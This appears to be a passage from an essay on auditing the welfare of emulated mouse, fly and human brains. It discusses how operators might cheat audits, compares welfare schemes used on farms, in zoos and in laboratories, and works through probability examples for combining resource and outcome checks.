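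An operator can evade resource measures without altering the mind. The simplest method is to load a spacious cage before the auditor arrives and remove it afterwards. The operator could also keep the cage but switch off the interface between visits, so the brain receives no input from it, or run undeclared copies in bad conditions. Another method is to speed up the emulation between checks. A mouse that runs at natural speed by day and ten times faster for 12 hours each night lives through 132 hours in every 24. If the rules allow 12 hours without food on the operator's clock, the mouse could go without food for 120 hours of its own time.

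No established method exists for catching these tricks in emulations, but general facts about software suggest what different checks could detect.

| Evasion | Log of every change | Rerun from a saved state | Inspection at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cage only during visits | Yes, if the log is honest | Yes | Probably |
| Interface switched off between visits | Yes, if the log is honest | Yes | Probably |
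| Faster running between visits | Only with an outside clock | No | Probably |
| Undeclared copies | No | No | No |

The operator's software writes the log, so the operator could falsify it. One safeguard is to send the auditor an hourly digest of the log, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the operator rewrites Tuesday's entries on Friday, the log will no longer match the digests. But a match would prove only that nobody changed the entries after the digests were calculated, and the entries may have been false when the software wrote them.

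A rerun can test whether the log entries are true. The auditor takes the mouse's saved state from Monday and runs it forward to Friday using the inputs and random numbers in the log. If the log is correct, the result should match Friday's saved state exactly. If the log records a pleasant cage but the mouse spent the week with its interface switched off, the rerun will almost certainly end in a different state.

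Exact reruns are possible for some models, including the fly models that Muñoz Arias ran. But on some hardware the order of calculations varies between runs, and the tiny rounding differences this causes can grow, so a standard would have to require software that produces identical results each time. Because a rerun also repeats any suffering, the auditor should rerun only a few short stretches, chosen at random.

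The auditor can't tell from reruns how fast the emulation ran, because its activity is the same at any speed if its surroundings speed up or slow down with it. The auditor has to compare the number of simulated steps with an outside clock, for example by recording the step count along with each hourly digest.

For random inspections, let *q* be the proportion of time that the declared mice spend in bad conditions. If the auditor inspects *n* randomly chosen mice at independent random times, the chance of finding at least one in bad conditions is

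1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If conditions are bad 10% of the time, 30 inspections have a 96% chance of detecting it. If they are bad 1% of the time, 30 inspections have only a 26% chance, and the auditor needs about 300 to reach 95%. The operator must also hand over the running state immediately, because even a short delay could give it time to load a happier mouse.

All three checks fail if the operator runs undeclared copies. The auditor chooses from a list the operator supplies, and copying a mouse leaves no trace in the original. The operator could keep one mouse in excellent conditions, with a completely accurate log, and run 99 others elsewhere. A second herd of cows would be harder to hide, because the farmer would need another barn and neighbours might see the animals.

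Hidden emulations still need hardware and electricity. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might expose secret laboratories, and adds that secrets are harder to keep when a project needs many staff. If each emulated mouse uses 2 kilowatts at natural speed, ten would use 20, so the operator of a site that declares ten mice but uses 100 kilowatts would have to explain the other 80. The operator might say that the rest powers other computing, so the auditor would need to check what those machines do. The operator could also cut the hidden mice's power use to roughly a tenth by running them at a tenth of natural speed.

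### Monitors with interests of their own

These checks are only as reliable as the people who carry them out. Chomanski's argument starts with a genie who offers to bring a frozen embryo to life if a man called Balthasar can control an implant that can change the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, and monstrous if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Most people are in between, so whether to accept depends on which institutions restrain Balthasar, and the people who run those institutions are no better than he is.

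Chomanski applies this to different kinds of oversight. Interest groups could gain control of a body that licenses emulation laboratories. Several studies found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence on how well research ethics boards protect the people in studies. Some scholars say the US Animal Welfare Act is poorly enforced. Sandberg has suggested encryption and tamper-resistant hardware, but Chomanski replies that ordinary people would have to introduce and enforce those protections too. Letting citizens challenge the rules might help, though he doubts that many voters would take the time to learn how emulations live.

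This evidence shows more clearly that oversight often disappoints than why it does. Child protection workers might fail because they cannot tell which children are in danger, not because they put their own interests first. Chomanski allows for both explanations, which call for different remedies. Better measures would help an honest auditor who lacks knowledge, but not one who wants to please the operator.

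Chomanski's main remedy is competition. Emulated people could earn money, pay agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if the first did a poor job. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes by treating them well. Chomanski admits that countries might instead compete for research laboratories by weakening their definitions of abuse.

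He doubts that competition would protect emulated animals. A mouse cannot easily communicate its choices, sign a contract or move to another country, so someone else would have to pay for its protection. If the operator paid, competition could make matters worse, because the most lenient auditor would win the most business.

Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give even people who don't care about the animals a reason to look for mistreated emulations, including undeclared copies. It would also give them a reason to hope for abuse, or even to arrange it. Chomanski suggests that operators' liability insurers might limit this danger. An insurer that had to pay for every proven case would want to do its own inspections of the laboratory.

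A person who sued would still have to prove that the mouse was suffering. If the operator had blocked its behaviour and retrained the readout, the best evidence might be a record of the edits, which the operator would have a strong reason to delete.

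## An audit that combines both kinds of measure

Combining resource and outcome measures makes an audit harder to cheat. If an operator loads a good cage for the auditor's visit, the mouse may still show distress, and if the operator edits the mouse instead, the auditor can still see that the cage has a bad floor. Using both also helps when the operator is honest, because each kind of measure detects problems that the other misses. Farms, zoos and laboratories already use mixed schemes, which differ a good deal in how they handle disagreements between the measures.

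### Mixed schemes on farms and in zoos

The Danish Animal Welfare Index tracks the welfare of farm animals across the country. For dairy cows, it uses 13 resource measures and 16 outcome measures. Otten, Rousing and colleagues (2020), in *A weak point analysis of welfare in Danish dairy herds*, tried it on 60 herds. Experts scored each possible finding from 0 to 100, as in the Danish pig study, and the overall score is an average across all 29 measures.

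No herd scored below 68 overall, although only 15.8% of the herds met the standard for water. Good scores on other measures made up for poor scores on water, an effect the researchers call "perfect compensation". If all the measures counted equally, a herd with 80 points on 28 of them and none for water would still score 77. The audit required 10 centimetres of trough per cow, compared with 6 in Welfare Quality, so many of the cows may not have been thirsty. Even if they had been, the overall scores would have been much the same.

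Otten and colleagues advise caution in using the score to judge a single herd. They found the water shortage by looking at the measures separately, and they also found it when they applied Welfare Quality's protocol to the same farms. The two protocols revealed different problems with behaviour, because a resource audit can only reveal a shortage of something on its list. Herds lost points under Welfare Quality because most of them never went out to pasture, which the Danish index does not record. They lost points under the Danish index for having too few of the rotating brushes that cows rub against, which Welfare Quality does not record.

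Zoos have to assess hundreds of species, many of them poorly studied. *An Animal Welfare Risk Assessment Process for Zoos* (Sherwen, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme with 15 resource measures and 5 outcome measures. At three Australian zoos, keepers, vets and managers met to score each enclosure from 0 to 2 on every measure. Enclosures that averaged 1.19 or less went on a list for urgent action. An enclosure with full marks for resources and 0 on all five outcome measures would average 1.5 and stay off the list. However, managers also received the separate scores and could act on any 0. Sherwen and colleagues call the scheme a risk assessment rather than a welfare assessment because three-quarters of its measures concern resources.

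A group of animals gets the score of its worst-off member on each outcome measure, so one animal that often behaves abnormally gives the whole enclosure a 0. An audit of emulations needs the same rule, or an operator could hide one suffering copy among 99 contented ones. The zoo assessors could also answer "unknown". They did so most often about behaviour, and the zoos used these answers to decide what to study next.

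Otherwise, an animal can score well just because its assessors don't know what to look for. The zoos' scores fell in the third year, shortly after a three-day staff workshop on welfare, and many of the newly recorded risks had been there all along. Invertebrates got the highest scores and mammals the lowest, perhaps because people know less about what can go wrong for an invertebrate. An emulated fly could get a high score for the same reason.

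### Engineering and performance standards in laboratories

Laboratory rules are the closest model for an emulated mouse. The National Academies' *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the main American reference, distinguishes engineering standards from performance standards. An engineering standard prescribes in detail how to achieve an outcome and allows no alternative. *Application of Performance Standards*, guidance from the laboratory accreditor AAALAC International, gives minimum cage sizes and temperature ranges as typical examples. A performance standard describes the outcome and lets the staff decide how to achieve it, so somebody has to keep checking that the outcome is being achieved.

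An auditor can check an engineering standard with resource measures, but a performance standard usually needs outcome measures as well. The Guide recommends a balance between the two kinds of standard. It has a table of minimum floor space for mice, but tells each laboratory's oversight committee to adjust the figures according to the animals' health, growth, reproduction, behaviour and use of the space. It also warns that well-meant additions can do harm. In some strains of mice, shelters and cage dividers made males fight, although an auditor using a checklist would have given credit for them.

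The minimums themselves are uncertain. The European Union's Directive 2010/63, which governs animal experiments, requires a cage of at least 330 square centimetres, with 80 for each mouse weighing between 25 and 30 grams. The National Academies' table, used in the United States, recommends at least 96.7 for a mouse of that weight. Four such mice in a cage of 330 square centimetres have 82.5 each, which meets the European minimum but not the American one. The National Academies base their figures on professional judgement and experience. They are preparing a new edition, but in 2026 the project's page, *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, still listed its committee as "in formation".

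### Reporting what each animal experienced

The European directive pairs its housing minimums with a report on what happened to the animals. Before an experiment, the authorities classify each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", meaning the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The directive's *Annex VIII Severity Classification of Procedures* bases the category on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience.

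Afterwards the laboratory reports the actual severity for each animal, which can be higher or lower than predicted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020) requires the report to reflect the most severe effects the animal experienced at any point. A mouse that spent one hour in severe pain and three weeks in comfort is reported as severe, and so is a mouse that spent a long time in moderate pain. Staff must also consider cumulative suffering. If a mouse dies because of the procedure, they report it as severe unless they have good grounds for a lower category.

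These reports matter because EU countries publish the figures every year, and a laboratory may not normally reuse an animal after a procedure that turned out to be severe. The housing rules and the severity reports are separate, so a laboratory cannot make up for severe pain with a larger cage.

Two other provisions of the European Union's directive would suit emulations well. Laboratories may not give an animal a drug that stops it showing pain unless they also give it adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. For an emulated mouse, this would rule out an edit that stops the limping and squealing but not the pain. The directive also continues to protect animals after a painkiller has removed their pain, as Najjar proposed for pain-free mice. But it covers only live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, so it does not protect an emulated mouse.

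Severity reports would need one change for emulations. Laboratories now report each use of an animal separately. An operator who ran a painful test 100 times from the same saved state should likewise report 100 uses, even though only one emulated mouse remains at the end and it remembers at most one of the runs.

### Four needs of an emulated mouse

Nobody has an emulated mouse to audit, so the design below is a sketch. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* (van der Staay, Goerlich and colleagues, 2025) recommends agreeing on a definition of welfare first, then on a framework, then choosing measures. In this sketch, welfare means how the mouse's life feels to it, if it feels anything. The framework is a list of four needs, each with its own checks. A full audit would cover more, including water, space and control over pauses.

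| Need | Specified resource | Signal that should arrive | Brain-state measure | Behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Suitable food within reach | Smell and taste, then nutrients in the gut | Hunger neurons quieten after a meal and stay quiet for a while | Eats in normal bouts and stops |
| Rest | Nest material, a regular cycle of light and dark, undisturbed hours | Touch and warmth of the nest, level of light | Slow waves of deep sleep, which weaken as the mouse sleeps | Builds a nest and sleeps about as long as a living mouse |
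| Freedom from pain | A harmless floor, and pain relief during procedures | None from the pain-sensing neurons, on a connection known to work | A calibrated readout stays low | Does not guard a limb or learn to avoid its cage |
| Company | A compatible mouse running at the same speed | The other mouse's smell, touch and calls | Neurons that respond to isolation quieten on reunion | Huddles and grooms without fighting |

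The resources mostly follow European rules for living mice. The auditor checks each signal by running the emulation with and without the resource. The outcome measures depend on what researchers know about living mice, and that knowledge is better for some needs than for others.

For food, the auditor can measure the activity of AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus. In a living mouse, they are active during hunger and quieten within seconds when the mouse finds food, but they stay quiet only if nutrients reach the gut. If an emulated mouse's neurons quietened at every meal but soon became active again, the interface would probably be delivering the taste of food without the nourishment. Beausoleil and colleagues point out that hunger keeps animals alive by making them look for food, and that the aim is to prevent hunger that is extreme, frequent or chronic. The auditor should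 therefore measure how long the activity lasts and not fail a mouse for being hungry before a meal.

When measuring rest, the auditor has to exclude pauses. An operator who stops the emulation for eight hours each night might count this as sleep, but no time passes for the brain, so it gets no rest. In living mice, the slow waves of deep sleep are stronger after a long time awake and weaken during sleep. If the emulation's slow waves do not change in this way, its builders may have left out whatever makes a mouse sleepy. The auditor should then mark this measure as unknown or the need for rest as not applicable, depending on what other tests show.

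Freedom from pain is the only one of the four needs for which the absence of a signal on the connection is a good sign. But a faulty connection would also carry no signal, so the auditor has to test it without hurting the mouse. In an emulation, the auditor can save the state, send a very brief pulse through the pain-sensing neurons, check that the next relay responds, and stop the run a few milliseconds later, before the activity has spread through the brain. The pulse tests only the first part of the route, but the mouse is unlikely to feel anything in so short a time.

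Company is the hardest need to assess. Researchers have found neurons in mice that become active during isolation and less active on reunion, but nobody has calibrated them as a measure of loneliness. Until somebody does, the auditor should rely mainly on behaviour. Company is also unlike most resources, because a companion may have feelings of its own and would then need auditing too. An operator could instead provide a scripted mouse with no brain model. The emulated mouse would still smell and feel this companion, but only the outcome measures could show whether the companion comforted it.

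### What a mixed result suggests

The auditor records each check as pass, fail, unknown or not applicable. The pattern of results for a single need gives a clue to the cause of any problem.

| Resource | Signal | Brain state | Behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | The mouse lacks the need, or the harm has not shown yet |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | The interface is not delivering the resource |
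| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | The brain model is faulty, or the standard is too low |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Something is hiding the signs, or the readout is wrong |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The virtual body is faulty, or the readout misses the problem |

If only the resource and its signal fail, the operator should usually provide the resource anyway, since virtual food is very easy to provide. If the mouse then eats eagerly, it had the need and the outcome measures missed it. Company is harder to provide, so the auditor may first want to test whether isolation changes the mouse at all.

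When the brain-state measure and behaviour disagree, either may be wrong. A mouse that limps while its pain readout stays low may have a badly simulated knee, which the auditor can check by moving the joint in the software. A high readout in a mouse that behaves normally is more worrying, because the operator may have edited out the signs of pain. The auditor should then look at the record of edits and try a second readout from other neurons.

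### Why an average should not decide the verdict

With four needs and four checks for each, the audit has 16 results. If a mouse passes everything except the brain-state measure for pain, its average is 15 out of 16, or 94%. An operator could advertise this as an excellent result even if the mouse were in agony, because plentiful food and a soft nest would raise the average without relieving the pain.

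Averages also look more precise than they can be. Beausoleil and colleagues note that people disagree about whether brief, severe pain is worse than much longer, moderate nausea, and that science cannot settle the question. They prefer grades in words, such as "mild" or "extreme". An audit can avoid much of the problem by reporting each need separately and basing the overall verdict on the worst confirmed result, as the severity reports for laboratory animals do.

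The word "confirmed" is important because a rule that fails a mouse for any single bad result would produce many false alarms. If each of the 16 checks wrongly fails 5% of healthy mice, and the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy mouse fails at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup> ≈ 56%.

If a fail counts only when a second, independent check agrees, the figure drops to about 4%. The second check has to start from a different saved state or use a different measure, because an exact rerun would repeat the error.

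Requiring confirmation also means that the audit misses more real problems. If each of two independent checks detects 70% of mice in pain, only 49% will be detected by both. A fail that the second check does not confirm should therefore lead to closer monitoring, and the operator should make any cheap improvements in the meantime.

### How much a second check adds

An example with invented figures shows what the auditor gains from combining the measures. Of 1,000 emulated mice, 200 have poor welfare, so each mouse has a 20% chance of poor welfare before the audit. The resource check passes 95% of the mice with good welfare and 60% of those with poor welfare. The outcome check passes 90% and 30%, respectively. For now, the two checks' errors are treated as independent.

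On the resource check alone, 760 mice with good welfare and 120 with poor welfare pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance of poor welfare from 20% to 120 / 880, or about 14%. The table shows the results of both checks together.

| Resource check | Outcome check | Mice with good welfare | Mice with poor welfare | Chance of poor welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 684 | 36 | 5% |
| Pass | Fail | 76 | 84 | 53% |
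| Fail | Pass | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| Fail | Fail | 4 | 56 | 93% |

A mouse that passes both checks has a 5% chance of poor welfare. One that fails the resource check but passes the outcome check has a 40% chance, twice as high as before the audit, so passing the outcome check does not offset failing the resource check. A mouse that passes the resource check but fails the outcome check has a 53% chance. An auditor who averaged the two results would give these last two mice the same score and would have no reason to look more closely at either.

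The value of a pass depends on how much more often good cases pass than bad ones. The auditor can update the odds of poor welfare with

new odds = old odds × (share of bad cases that pass) / (share of good cases that pass).

The odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. A resource pass multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.95, and an outcome pass multiplies them by 0.30 / 0.90. The final odds are about 0.053, which is a 5% chance.

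If the outcome check passes 90% of the bad cases as well as 90% of the good ones, the last fraction is 1 and the chance stays at about 14%. This could happen if a trained interface produced normal behaviour whatever the state of the brain. The auditor would learn nothing from the outcome measure, though including it would make the audit look more thorough. Before adding a measure, an auditor should ask how often it passes subjects known to be doing badly. For an emulated mouse, the only evidence of this may come from living mice and deliberate tests on the emulation.

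The assumption of independence is also optimistic. A fault in the brain model could cause pain unrelated to the cage and also disrupt the neurons in the readout, so both checks would miss the pain. In the worst case, the 60 mice with poor welfare that pass the outcome check all pass the resource check too. The chance of poor welfare after both passes is then 60 / 744, or about 8%. This is slightly higher than the chance after passing the outcome check alone, which is 60 / 780, or about 7.7%, because the resource check has removed 36 contented mice and none with poor welfare. Measures that depend on different assumptions are therefore more useful than several versions of the same measure.

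### How the balance shifts with fidelity

The best mix of measures depends on why an emulation is likely to be doing badly. A faithful emulation will mostly suffer for the same reasons as a living animal, such as hunger or a bad floor, and a resource check can find these causes. An emulation with many faults may suffer from the faults themselves.

A resource check might fail 90% of the mice whose poor welfare comes from their surroundings and 5% of all other mice, including those whose poor welfare comes from a fault in the brain. As before, 20% of the mice have poor welfare. If the surroundings cause nine-tenths of the poor welfare, a pass reduces the chance that a mouse has poor welfare from 20% to about 5%. If they cause only one-tenth, a pass reduces it to about 19%. These figures are invented too, but they show why the same cage inspection can be good evidence for one emulation and poor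 evidence for another.

| Emulation | Resource measures | Outcome measures | Basis for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fly models | Of little use, because most needs are missing | Of little use, because the interface produces much of the behaviour | None yet |
| Mouse with known faults | A minimum standard | Essential, though many results will be unknown | Mainly outcomes |
| Faithful mouse | Good evidence, with rules from living mice | Good evidence, with calibrated readouts | Both |
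| Faithful human | Mainly the means to complain and be heard | Self-report, supported by brain-state measures | Mainly what the person says |

An auditor of today's fly models should not give a pass or a fail. Most entries would be "not applicable" or "unknown", and a certificate of good welfare would mislead people about how much anyone knows. The audit could still record what the model includes and recommend easy precautions, such as not running more copies than an experiment needs. The operator should ask for a new audit after adding anything that might create a need, such as working neuromodulators or a better memory.

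An emulated mouse with known faults needs the most thorough outcome checks, although its readouts are the least reliable. The operator should meet the full resource standard from the first day, since it is cheap and the mouse may need everything on the list. But the auditor should spend most of the time examining the mouse's brain and behaviour and checking whether the known faults affect the measures.

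Resource measures become more useful when the emulated mouse is faithful to a living one. The auditor can then rely on logs of food, nest material and company for routine monitoring, and check outcomes at random times. The outcome checks are still necessary because an update to the brain model could suddenly introduce a fault, and because the standard for living mice may be too low.

An emulated human could complain, which would change the audit more than better readouts would. The person could name a need that nobody had put on the list, as Kate Bainbridge would have done if anyone had asked her. The auditor could also ask the person what they felt whenever a readout rose, which would help test the other measures.

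Auditors should treat a complaint as a failed check and investigate it even if every other check passes, since brain recordings are a poor guide to pain even in living people. A lack of complaints should not count as a pass, because someone who never complains may be content, afraid of the operator, or unable to get a message out.

Resource measures would therefore still matter for an emulated human, but the most important resource would be a reliable way to complain. The person needs a way to communicate that the operator cannot filter, private time with the auditor, and a memory that lasts from one interview to the next. Memory matters because an operator could respond to a complaint by restoring a state saved before the person made it. To test for this, the auditor could ask the person to choose a secret word at each interview and repeat it at the next. A person who forgot the word might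 just have a poor memory, but if they did not remember the interview at all, the auditor would have good reason to inspect the saved states.
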